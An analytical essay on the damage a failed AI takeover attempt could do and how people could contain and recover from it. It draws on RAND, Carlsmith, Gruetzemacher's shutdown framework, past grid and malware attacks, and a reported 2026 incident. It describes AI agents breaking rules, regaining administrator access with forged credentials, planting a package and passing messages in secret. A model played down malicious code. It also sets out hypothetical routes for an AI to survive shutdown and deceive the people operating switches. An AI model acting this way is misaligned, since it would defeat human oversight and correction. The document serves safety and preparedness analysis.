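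The blackout figures are older and more hypothetical. Lloyd's modelled three versions of an attack that leaves 15 states and Washington DC without power. The costs are US economic losses over five years, and the time is how long it takes to restore power to 90% of the region.

| Version | Generators damaged | Time to restore 90% | Lost output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 2 weeks | $243 billion |
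| Slower recovery | 50 | 3 weeks | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 4 weeks | $1,024 billion |

Losing the same 50 generators costs more than twice as much if repairs take an extra week, so the speed of recovery matters as much as the attack. Direct losses of business revenue make up about a quarter of the total in the standard scenario. Lloyd's gives no death toll. Few people are hurt at first, but others die later in road accidents, in the summer heat and in hospitals whose backup generators fail. A chemical leak into the water supply also makes 10,000 people ill.

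In a summary for the press, Lloyd's (2015) called the scenario unlikely but probable enough, by a benchmark of once in 200 years, that insurers should be able to withstand it. It also warned that scenarios are not predictions. The grid and the methods for attacking it have changed since 2015, so the estimate is best read as a rough indication of what a long blackout costs.

An AI would need more than hacking skill to cause a long blackout. The hackers in the scenario study the grid for months, consult power engineers about the likely effects, and stay hidden while they disable safety systems. OpenAI's agents were far too conspicuous to do this, and METR had found agents weak at stealth early in the year. A less ambitious attack that cut power for hours or days would require less patience. AI abilities are also improving fast enough that agents may not remain weak at stealth.

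### Pandemics and nuclear war

WHO's figure for COVID-19 counts every death above the number predicted from past trends, so it includes people who died because hospitals could not treat them. Officially reported COVID-19 deaths were lower, at 7.0 million, according to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026). The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths. The total is still uncertain. An earlier WHO estimate, in *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), ranged from 13.3 million to 16.6 million for 2020 and 2021 alone.

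An AI could do some of the work of designing a pathogen on a computer, but RAND concluded that it would need human helpers or generally capable robots to make and release it, as The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports. An AI could try to hire people or deceive them into helping, but it would have to manage them for months without arousing suspicion. That would require the strategic judgement that METR found lacking in early 2026.

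People who wanted to start a pandemic would be more useful accomplices. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* ranks bioweapons and cyberattacks as the most worrying near-term uses of AI as a weapon, partly because so much of the work is done in software. It lists advanced nuclear arms among the long-term dangers. However, it covers deliberate misuse by humans, and an AI that helps a terrorist has not necessarily attempted a takeover.

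RAND considered three ways that AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI could deceive officials with false messages or manipulated sensor data, or an AI could take control of nuclear systems through computer networks. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that RAND took deception and unauthorised control seriously, though it did not think they would lead to extinction. Deception seems easier than taking control, since the AI would not have to break into a launch system, but several officials would have to believe the lie and act on it.

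In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, RAND researchers described six ways that AI could cause a major war and argued that it probably would not. No public evidence suggests that an AI of late 2026 could launch nuclear weapons by itself. A large nuclear exchange might not count as a failed takeover attempt, because if it destroyed the governments of several major countries, the main human institutions would not be working even though the AI had lost.

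### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined whether an AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a global catastrophe that left survivors.

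**Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too many people, spread too widely, for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

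The team could not rule out extinction by disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could perhaps kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them too to cause extinction.

Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people produce each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, whereas ordinary climate change would leave somewhere to live, if only near the poles. RAND accepted these gases as a true extinction threat but could not say how an AI would help cause it. Somebody would have to make the gases on an industrial scale while hiding the purpose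 from everyone who might object.

RAND concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had extinction as an objective, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive humans for long enough, and the ability to keep running without them. At present, an AI could not keep running without humans. After enough deaths, the infrastructure it depends on "would almost certainly shut down", and the AI would stop before it reached the survivors.

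An AI could also combine methods, which would make the task somewhat easier. A pathogen would not need to kill more than 99% of people if the AI also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. Even a population large enough to recover would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that an advanced AI would not be limited to the three methods RAND's researchers thought of. It also argues that an AI could take power first and kill people later, by any means and at any pace. The second objection is a good reason not to treat RAND's findings as reassurance about a successful takeover, but it matters less for a failed one, because the AI never gets that time. For a failed attempt, the relevant question is whether an AI could kill everyone before it had control, which is the narrow question RAND asked.

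A disaster could cause mass death and still fall far short of extinction. One 300 times as deadly as COVID-19 would kill more than six billion people and leave over a billion alive. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in an earlier RAND assessment for the US government, likewise distinguish catastrophes that set back civilisation worldwide from those that end the species. Sienicki and Sienicki add two outcomes that humans could survive biologically: the permanent collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human influence over its future. They require separate evidence for each step from a serious incident to any of these outcomes, including evidence that recovery would fail.

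### Carlsmith's estimate of how often large failures stop short

Carlsmith's 2021 report is one of the few to estimate how likely a very costly AI failure would be to become a takeover. It breaks the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

Carlsmith's first three steps are that people can build AI systems capable of planning and of understanding power (65%), that they have strong incentives to do so (80%), and that safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones (40%). He then gives a 65% chance that some of these systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. If that happens, he gives a 40% chance that the failures grow until they permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and a 60% chance that they stop short of that.

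Multiplying the first four figures gives about a 13.5% chance of trillion-dollar failures by 2070. That includes roughly 8% for failures that stop short of disempowering humanity and a little over 5% for those that end in disempowerment. By these estimates, a trillion-dollar AI disaster would be more likely than not to leave humans in control.

A trillion dollars in damage is a lower threshold than it may seem. Carlsmith compares it to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. The extreme version of the Lloyd's blackout scenario would pass the threshold by itself, even though power returns within weeks.

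Not all of the 60% would be failed takeover attempts. The trillion dollars is a total across many systems, some of which might seek money or influence without trying to take over. Carlsmith also describes outcomes in which people cannot remove a misaligned AI, perhaps because it has made too many copies of itself, and end up sharing power with it. Not everyone would be disempowered in such a case, but people would not have regained control.

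In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from about 5% to more than 10%, but did not say in the report which steps had changed. If the whole increase came from the step between trillion-dollar damage and disempowerment, the probability of that step would rise from 40% to at least 78%, and at most 22% of large failures would stop short of disempowerment. If it came from the earlier steps, that share would still be 60%. Carlsmith called the original numbers "unstable" and found that low and high guesses for each step gave totals from about 1% to about 40%.

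### Which of these bounds are firm

The lower bounds are the best supported because they are based on past events. An AI can break into a company without human direction, and a pandemic can kill more than 20 million people without bringing down the world's governments. A failed attempt could therefore be at least as deadly as COVID-19 if an AI could start a comparable pandemic.

The strongest upper bound on the damage is that an AI cannot kill everyone and keep operating if it needs people to maintain its power supply and hardware. This is a reason to expect survivors, but it barely limits the number of deaths, since the machines might keep running long enough for billions to die. This bound will also weaken as robots take over more of the maintenance. RAND's limit on the damage from nuclear weapons does not depend on AI, but it depends on estimates of how much smoke would reach the upper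 atmosphere.

The cost of a long blackout is a modelled guess about an event with no close precedent, and Carlsmith's 60% is one person's judgement from before today's agents existed. The most important uncertainty is whether an AI could get people to do physical work for it without their realising the work's purpose. If it could, the death toll might be closer to that of a pandemic. Otherwise, a failed attempt in the next few years would probably do most of its damage through computer networks and whatever depends on them.

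## Shutting down networks, data centres and power to stop an AI

An AI that does its damage through computer networks also needs those networks, along with data centres and electricity, so people can stop it by cutting them off. Switching off one data centre would not be enough. As Vox explains, models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once, and a rogue AI could copy itself onto any other server it can reach. The further it spreads, the more of the networks and power supply people have to shut down, and hospitals, banks and water companies depend on these too.

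### Matching the response to the incident

Gruetzemacher's framework for managing loss-of-control incidents, published in May 2026, treats accidents and adversaries differently. An accident ends once the systems involved are disconnected, so Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt share trading when prices plunge or shut down a nuclear reactor when its readings leave the safe range. Engineers install the breakers in advance and can reset them quickly. If someone disables a breaker, the systems should stay disconnected.

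An adversarial AI adapts to whatever people do, so a circuit breaker that resets quickly might only give it another chance. To deal with such an AI, Gruetzemacher borrows the escalation ladder from nuclear strategy. Officials start with narrow measures and move up to harsher ones, each of which needs approval from a higher authority, and they keep every measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone. Circuit breakers are politically easy to adopt and could be installed now, but escalation needs the kind of legal authority that governments reserve for national security.

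The framework sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Against an adversarial AI | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems, up to one data centre | Automatic off switches; limits on how fast AI systems can act |
| 1 | Cutting networks; closing groups of data centres; disabling robots | Emergency shutdown orders across a country |
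| 2 | Cutting national power and industrial production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Companies can carry out Class 0 measures alone. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face break-in. When its monitoring system raises an alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, staff had let the test run for another week after an alert.

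Such a rule can work only as well as the monitoring it relies on. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios, half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time.

Gruetzemacher expects that a shutdown will usually need to cover either one data centre or a great many, because an AI that has escaped from one has probably spread widely. The best opportunity to stop a capable AI is just after it escapes, while it still relies on a few computers that people can identify. Closing data centres would do much less against a swarm of weaker agents running on household devices, even though each agent would be easy to defeat on its own.

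### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Gruetzemacher's rule is that officials should use a class of measures only when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measures would do. The framework gives no figures. Stated this simply, the rule also leaves out the chance that the alarm is false and the chance that the shutdown fails. With those included, a shutdown is worthwhile if

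chance the alarm is real × share of the damage prevented × damage threatened > cost of the shutdown.

Suppose an AI appears to be spreading through a country's networks and threatens $500 billion of damage. Closing the networks for three days would cost $60 billion, at $20 billion a day, and would prevent 60% of the damage, or $300 billion, if the alarm is real. The shutdown is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the alarm is real is above 20%. At 10%, it would save $30 billion on average, which is half its cost. Simply comparing $500 billion with $60 billion would still favour a shutdown, because that comparison ignores the chance of a false alarm and the damage a shutdown wouldn't prevent.

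Officials could also wait a day to find out whether the alarm is real. Suppose they currently put the chance at 30%, and a day's checking would settle the question. Waiting could spare them an unnecessary shutdown, but it would give the AI time to spread if the alarm is real, so a later shutdown would prevent less harm.

| Decision | Average net saving |
|---|---|
| Shut down now, preventing 60% of the damage | $30 billion |
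| Check for a day, then prevent 40% if the alarm is real | $42 billion |
| Check for a day, then prevent 30% if the alarm is real | $27 billion |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the right choice can depend on how fast the AI is spreading, which may be what officials know least about.

The formula's results are much harder to accept for Class 2. Suppose that cutting the power would kill ten million people and would certainly prevent an AI from killing five billion. By the formula, the government should cut the power even if the chance of a real attack is only 1%, because doing so would save 50 million lives on average, more than the ten million lost. Yet 99 times out of 100, the government would have killed ten million people when there was no attack. Anyone who could fake a convincing alarm could also cause these deaths.

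Gruetzemacher avoids this result by requiring extremely high confidence, and approval at the highest political level, before any Class 2 measure. This test is far stricter than proportionality, and Gruetzemacher concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. A government that insisted on it might never use these measures in time. Risking that delay seems better than risking an unnecessary shutdown while nobody can estimate the chance of a takeover to within a factor of ten, but it means that governments can't depend on cutting national power as a last resort.

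### Removing the AI before switching things back on

Containment stops an AI from acting but does not destroy it. If people reconnect everything while copies remain, they face the same threat as before. Computers that ran the AI before the shutdown may run it again when they restart.

The AI may also have prepared for a shutdown. In Gruetzemacher's example, it splits its weights among many household devices and leaves a small program running that follows the news. When reports suggest that governments are relaxing the shutdown, the program sends a prompt that the AI wrote in advance, and the AI starts up again across the devices. The AI would need to have gained access to a huge number of devices beforehand without anyone noticing. After restarting, it would run very slowly, but it would know how people had beaten it.

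OpenAI faced a mild version of this problem in July 2026. Rebuilding Artifactory had not changed the agents' willingness to break the rules, and they were using it as a message board again the night after testing resumed.

Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until checks are complete. Governments could also restore power but leave networks disconnected, or replace the networks and computers. Replacement would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. A hidden AI would keep quiet, and people would be increasingly tempted to reconnect the networks.

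Meanwhile, the cost of the shutdown keeps rising. In the example above, the shutdown prevents $300 billion of damage and costs $20 billion a day, so beyond fifteen days it costs more than it saves, even if the alarm was certainly real. The daily cost would probably rise too, because supply chains for food and medicine rely on computers and could break down after a few days without them. Repairs would add to the total.

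### RAND's three global options

If an AI had already spread around the world, one country might try to stop it everywhere at once. The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might carry out quickly and alone. It assumes an AI so dangerous that extreme collateral damage might be acceptable.

People could fight a rogue AI with specialised AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power it needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI and delete it. Neither tool exists, and a hunter/killer might need as much independence as its target to win, in which case people could lose control of it too. Its main advantage is that people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered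 machines. Gruetzemacher thinks these tools would be more useful for removing an AI after containment, because they cannot immediately cut off what it needs to run.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to work together. Vermeer considered three ways to do it.

- The largest network operators could all stop announcing which addresses they can reach, which would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.
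- The US government could close the root servers of the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory that would last about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- People could physically disconnect undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and links within countries would still carry some.

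Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt it down without the internet.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics on the ground. The strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so hitting a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, so many data centres might survive while the power grid around them failed. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer also warns that if the AI had backups or shielded robots, the pulse could hurt humans more than it hurt the AI.

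Vermeer considered AI tools the most likely of the three options to work, but found none of them reliable. The preliminary study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, which Vermeer expects to be better when people know where the AI is. Local measures matter more for a failed attempt in the next few years, because the agents that METR studied in early 2026 could not have kept a large rogue deployment going against a determined company, let alone spread around the world.

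### Plans and legal powers

Governments have done little visible planning for these decisions. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues noted that the US National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. They called for emergency drills and for "triggers" that would start a response. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) still found no clear thresholds for when an incident should count as an emergency. They warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of enough resources before anyone detects it.

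A government could base its decision to order a shutdown on whether people can still reverse what is happening. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a five-level warning scale on which people start to lose this ability at level 4. A government that wants a shutdown to work would have to act at level 3, when the evidence is weaker and the public may see no emergency.

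Officials may not know that they are dealing with an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a worldwide cyberattack. Participants learned only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and even then they weren't told the agents' motives. A real government could spend that week preparing to retaliate against another country. The delay is realistic, since Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into without knowing whose agents had done it.

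In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the think tank proposed powers to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the think tank's report, told TIME that ministers might otherwise have to rely on laws written 20 or 50 years ago without AI in mind.

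According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, some British MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government close data centres if an AI posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. The government rejected the idea in September 2026. As Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports, a spokesperson argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere.

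That objection is good if the AI is running abroad but poor if it is running in British data centres. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, describes a narrower power the government has sought, which would let ministers order energy, water, transport and health companies to disable or remove a supplier's products. This could help remove a dangerous AI from essential services, but the proposal concerns risky suppliers in general and would not by itself stop the AI from running.

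### Whether a far more capable AI would have prepared for all this

A much more capable AI would presumably foresee every measure described here. It could spread before doing anything hostile, hide copies of itself, and become so important to power companies and hospitals that nobody would dare switch it off. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that people often dismiss containment planning for this reason.

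Gruetzemacher replies that people do not have to outsmart such an AI if they build defences on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. Power stations could have manual shutdown controls that no hacker can override, and restarting them could require two people to be physically present. Robots could be designed to stop working unless their hardware regularly received a coded authorisation from humans. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed something similar for advanced AI chips in 2024, as Axios recounts, though existing versions of the technology would need much better protection against tampering. With such defences, an AI would have to rely on riskier methods, such as persuading people to help it.

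The reply is convincing if the AI strikes before it is ready, perhaps because it expects its developer to replace it soon, but less so if the AI has waited until it is ready. A manual switch is useless if the AI has deceived the people who operate the switch, and many of these protections would do little unless most countries adopted them.

Gruetzemacher also expects strong defences to deter an AI from attacking. But building them might prompt an attack, because an AI that expects its chances of success to fall has more reason to act before the defences are finished.

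## Restoring power and computers: the Ukrainian grid attacks and NotPetya

After an attack or a deliberate shutdown, people have to get electricity and computers working again without letting the attacker back in. The best evidence on how long this takes comes from attacks by human hackers, a faulty software update and an ordinary blackout. In these cases power came back within a day, but damaged computer systems took ten days to almost a year to recover.

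### Ukraine, December 2015

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, operators at a power company in western Ukraine saw the cursors on their screens moving by themselves and opening circuit breakers, the switches that connect customers to the supply. Hackers had taken over the controls, and they hit three regional companies within half an hour. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), they opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The US government attributes the attack to the Russian state.

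The hackers had probably got in by emailing infected documents to staff as early as May 2014. They had also planned to slow the repairs. During the attack they corrupted the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, so nobody could close the breakers remotely. They wiped hard drives and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. They also flooded one company's call centre with calls for three hours, which stopped customers from reporting where the power was out.

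Power still returned within about six hours, because the companies sent engineers to the substations to close the breakers by hand. The substations still had manual controls from Soviet times, according to SEJ's *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense*. Lee and Conway, in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, give most of the credit to the operators, who already knew how to run the grid by hand when lightning struck or equipment failed.

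Lee and Conway, who both helped investigate, think people are wrong to treat the six-hour recovery as a defensive success. The companies were still running substations by hand more than two months later, and went almost a year without automatic control. During that time, they had to send someone out for switching that an operator would normally do from a desk.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS, rates the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because few of the country's customers lost power, and only for hours. Manual switching has therefore been proven only for a few dozen substations. A company with enough crews to restore 20 substations in six hours would need 60 hours to restore 200, and by then the batteries that run a substation's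 own equipment may be flat.

CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), the US government's account, relies on interviews with staff because the American team could not examine the technical evidence itself. It advises companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". This advice was unusual in 2016 because most emergency plans dealt with broken equipment, and it applies equally to an AI that has taken over the controls.

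### The 2016 malware

On 17 December 2016, hackers used malware known as Industroyer or CrashOverride to disconnect a transmission substation near Kyiv. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, puts the loss at about 200 megawatts, a fifth of the city's consumption, for an hour. The outage was shorter than the one in 2015, but the method was more dangerous. According to Lee and Conway, the 2015 attack took 20 people 45 minutes of manual work. The malware could do the same job in 45 seconds, at any transmission substation anywhere with the same equipment.

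The hackers also seem to have wanted to destroy equipment. Dragos, the industrial security company that Lee runs, argues that the blackout was only the first step of a larger attack. The malware contained a tool for disabling the relays that protect lines and transformers. It also deleted files, leaving operators unable to see the state of the network. Operators might then have hurried to reconnect everything by hand, which had worked a year earlier. With the relays disabled, reconnecting a line could have burned out the equipment.

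SecurityWeek reports that Joe Slowik, the Dragos researcher behind this reconstruction, believes the hackers hoped to cause wider outages and a destructive event. He infers this from their code, but it is hard to see another reason for attacking the relays. The plan failed because the malware sent its commands to the wrong network addresses, not because of Ukraine's defences.

If Slowik is right, the repair crews would have done the worst damage themselves by reconnecting the power. An AI could also plan an attack around how people usually respond. Crews can guard against this by testing the relays before they reconnect anything, but testing prolongs the blackout, and people without power will press them to skip it.

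### Restarting a grid from nothing

In both Ukrainian attacks, most of the country's grid kept running, so engineers could reconnect the blacked-out areas to a live supply. Spain and Portugal had much less live supply to reconnect to on 28 April 2025. At 12:33 pm, rising voltage made generators disconnect one after another, and within seconds nearly 60 million people lost power. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. Portugal's transmission network was fully working again soon after midnight, and Spain's by about 4 am.

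Engineers call this kind of restart a black start. Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Operators therefore begin with the few stations that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric dams. They use one of these to energise a line to a larger station and start it. Then they reconnect customers in small blocks, because supply has to match demand at every moment. If they add too large a block, the generators slow down and disconnect, and the operators have to begin again. They usually build up several separate areas this way, then synchronise them and join them.

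Spain could also draw power from France and Morocco. After an attack on many countries at once, neighbours might have none to spare. The Iberian operators had working control systems and undamaged equipment, so the 12 to 16 hours they took to restore power is close to a best case for a blackout of that size.

Recovery takes far longer if large transformers are destroyed. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build them to order. In 2024 the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council reported that buyers were waiting 80 to 210 weeks for one (about one and a half to four years). A grid can usually route power around a single lost transformer, and some companies keep spares, but a spare built for one site may not fit another. If the 2016 malware had worked at many substations, some areas might have faced months of rationed power instead of an hour's blackout.

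### Newer attacks on power systems

The security company Mandiant reported that Russian military hackers caused another Ukrainian outage in October 2022, during a wave of missile strikes. Lee and Conway count more than twenty groups that target industrial control systems, up from five in 2018. They are particularly worried about PIPEDREAM, a set of hacking tools that works across many industries, which Dragos and US agencies found before anyone had used it. One tool can now work at many sites because companies have standardised their equipment for good business reasons.

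In December 2025 hackers attacked Poland's energy system. World Game Workshop's *After major Poland energy grid cyberattack, CISA issues warning to U.S. audience* relays a Polish finding that they targeted 30 wind and solar farms, among other sites. According to Manufacturing Business Technology, they also compromised a combined heat and power plant and a manufacturing company. CyberScoop reports that they entered through vulnerable internet-connected devices, then released malware that wiped data. They damaged the units that carry out remote commands, and grid operators could no longer see or control the sites properly.

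Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the country had defended itself successfully. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reports that nearly 500,000 people could have lost their heating. The public was spared, but the owners of the damaged sites still had to replace equipment, much as the Ukrainian companies did after the power came back.

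### NotPetya and Maersk

NotPetya shows what it takes to rebuild a whole company's computers. Russian military hackers released this malware on 27 June 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian tax program, and it spread to companies around the world. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the malware had permanently destroyed the data. The White House estimated the damage across all victims at $10 billion.

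The Danish company Maersk, which then carried about a fifth of the world's container shipping, lost nearly its whole network to NotPetya, as the journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018. The hardest thing to replace was the network directory, which recorded every user and machine and what each was allowed to do. Maersk had about 150 copies on different servers. The copies constantly updated one another, so the company had treated each as a backup for the rest. NotPetya wiped them all except one in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to take the server offline.

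The Ghana office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee flew to Nigeria with a hard drive and handed it to a colleague, who carried it to England.

After recovering the directory, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 personal computers and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe. Some staff went on rebuilding software for nearly two months. In the meantime, employees took bookings through private email and messaging apps, and Snabe said that shipping volumes fell by only about 20%. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

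The company had plenty of copies but no deliberate offline backup, and it survived because a power cut had taken one copy offline. Its staff could also buy new laptops, hire consultants and board aeroplanes because most other companies' computers still worked, which might not be true after a wider attack.

### Repairing 8.5 million machines by hand

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, but the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, many machines were crashing each time they started, before they could download the correction.

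Someone had to go to each of these machines, start it in a restricted mode and delete one file. On encrypted computers they also had to type in a long recovery key. If half of the 8.5 million machines needed 15 minutes each, the work took more than a million hours, or a year's work for over 500 people. Most of it was finished quickly because thousands of organisations shared it. CrowdStrike said that 97% of affected machines were working again within six days.

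| Event | Scale | Main service restored | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers | 6 hours | Almost a year |
| Maersk, 2017 | 49,000 computers | 10 days | About 2 months |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers | 97% in 6 days | Longer for the rest |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Nearly 60 million people | 12 to 16 hours | No major equipment to replace |

CrowdStrike's customers had an easier recovery than they might have, because everyone soon knew the cause, the data was intact, and the same fix worked everywhere. If the update had wiped the machines, their owners would have needed clean backups as well as people to install them.

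### What sets the length of a recovery

Recovery takes as long as its slowest part. Crews might restore power by hand in six hours, while rebuilding the control computers takes ten days and replacing a burned-out transformer takes two years. In that case, customers may have light the same evening, but the grid stays fragile until the transformer is replaced. Trained staff cannot make up for a missing transformer, and spare transformers are no use to a company that has lost its only record of its network.

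All of this assumes the attacker has gone. Suppose rebuilding a network takes ten days and each attempt has a 50% chance of leaving the attacker a way back in. The owners then need two attempts on average, or 20 days. If the chance is 90%, they need ten attempts on average, or 100 days. These estimates are optimistic for an AI attacker, because they assume it returns at once and learns nothing between attempts.

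Owners may also struggle to tell whether they have succeeded. Lee and Conway describe power companies that cannot tell after a failure whether a hacker was involved, because they keep no record of the commands passing between their machines. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the 2015 attack in Ukraine was not fully understood until two months after the power came back.

### OpenAI's two clean-ups in July 2026

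OpenAI had to clean up after its own agents twice because its first attempt was too narrow. It rebuilt Artifactory, the software library the agents had been misusing. This closed one route to the internet, but the agents found a different flaw. According to OpenAI, the agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt copy went into service.

On 9 July an agent contaminated the new copy by replacing a trusted package in Artifactory's store with one of its own, under the original name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other machine ran the package. If one had, staff could have wiped that machine and then infected it again by reinstalling from their own library. Attackers can contaminate a backup in the same way if they can reach it from the damaged network.

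Agents regained administrator access on 19 July by forging passes with the leftover keys and code. The earlier agents had left no hidden program running, so a search for malicious programs could have found nothing. Any capable agent that came across the file of keys and instructions could use it to gain the same access.

The second clean-up was much broader. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They wiped the machines they knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. They later removed Artifactory from the agents' environment. This time they also kept the agents switched off.

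Even so, this was an easy case for recovery. OpenAI owned the computers its agents ran on and could switch them off. The agents were trying to pass a test and made no known effort to survive a clean-up. An AI attempting a takeover would have reason to hide many such files on computers belonging to people who had never heard of the incident.

Hugging Face could not always tell what its intruders had left behind, because the agents had scattered code from their hacking test across its servers, and some of it looked exactly like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. According to the SANS Institute, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The institute recommends this over reconstructing an attacker's route from evidence that an AI may have made up. Rebuilding everything suspicious wastes some effort but requires less investigation. It depends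 on having copies that the attacker never reached.

### When the repairers depend on AI

Ukraine's engineers could repair the grid by hand, using their own knowledge, but Hugging Face's staff turned to AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the companies' safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. They ran it on their own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that AI reduced days of work to hours.

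Hugging Face sensibly advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it, but it does not discuss the risk that it had handed the investigation to another copy of the attacker. At the time, it did not know which model had attacked it and thought it might be one with downloadable weights. The attacker turned out to be OpenAI's, so the choice did no harm.

The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research knowingly took a similar risk by relying on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They used roughly $400,000 worth of the model to produce well over a thousand pages of analysis. It missed a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two sets of records. Yet Wijk and colleagues say the inquiry would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI.

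The researchers had to consider that the model might be lying, and they worried that reading about agents working together against the rules might encourage it. Having a second copy of the model check the first did not help much. When asked to review the summary that had played down an agent's malicious code change, the second copy suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

The choice of reviewer matters. Suppose an attacker has left 200 ways back into a network, and an AI reviewer misses one in ten. The first reviewer would miss 20. A second reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's would miss only two of those. A second copy of the same model may miss the same 20, and if the model is hiding something on purpose, adding more copies may not reveal it.

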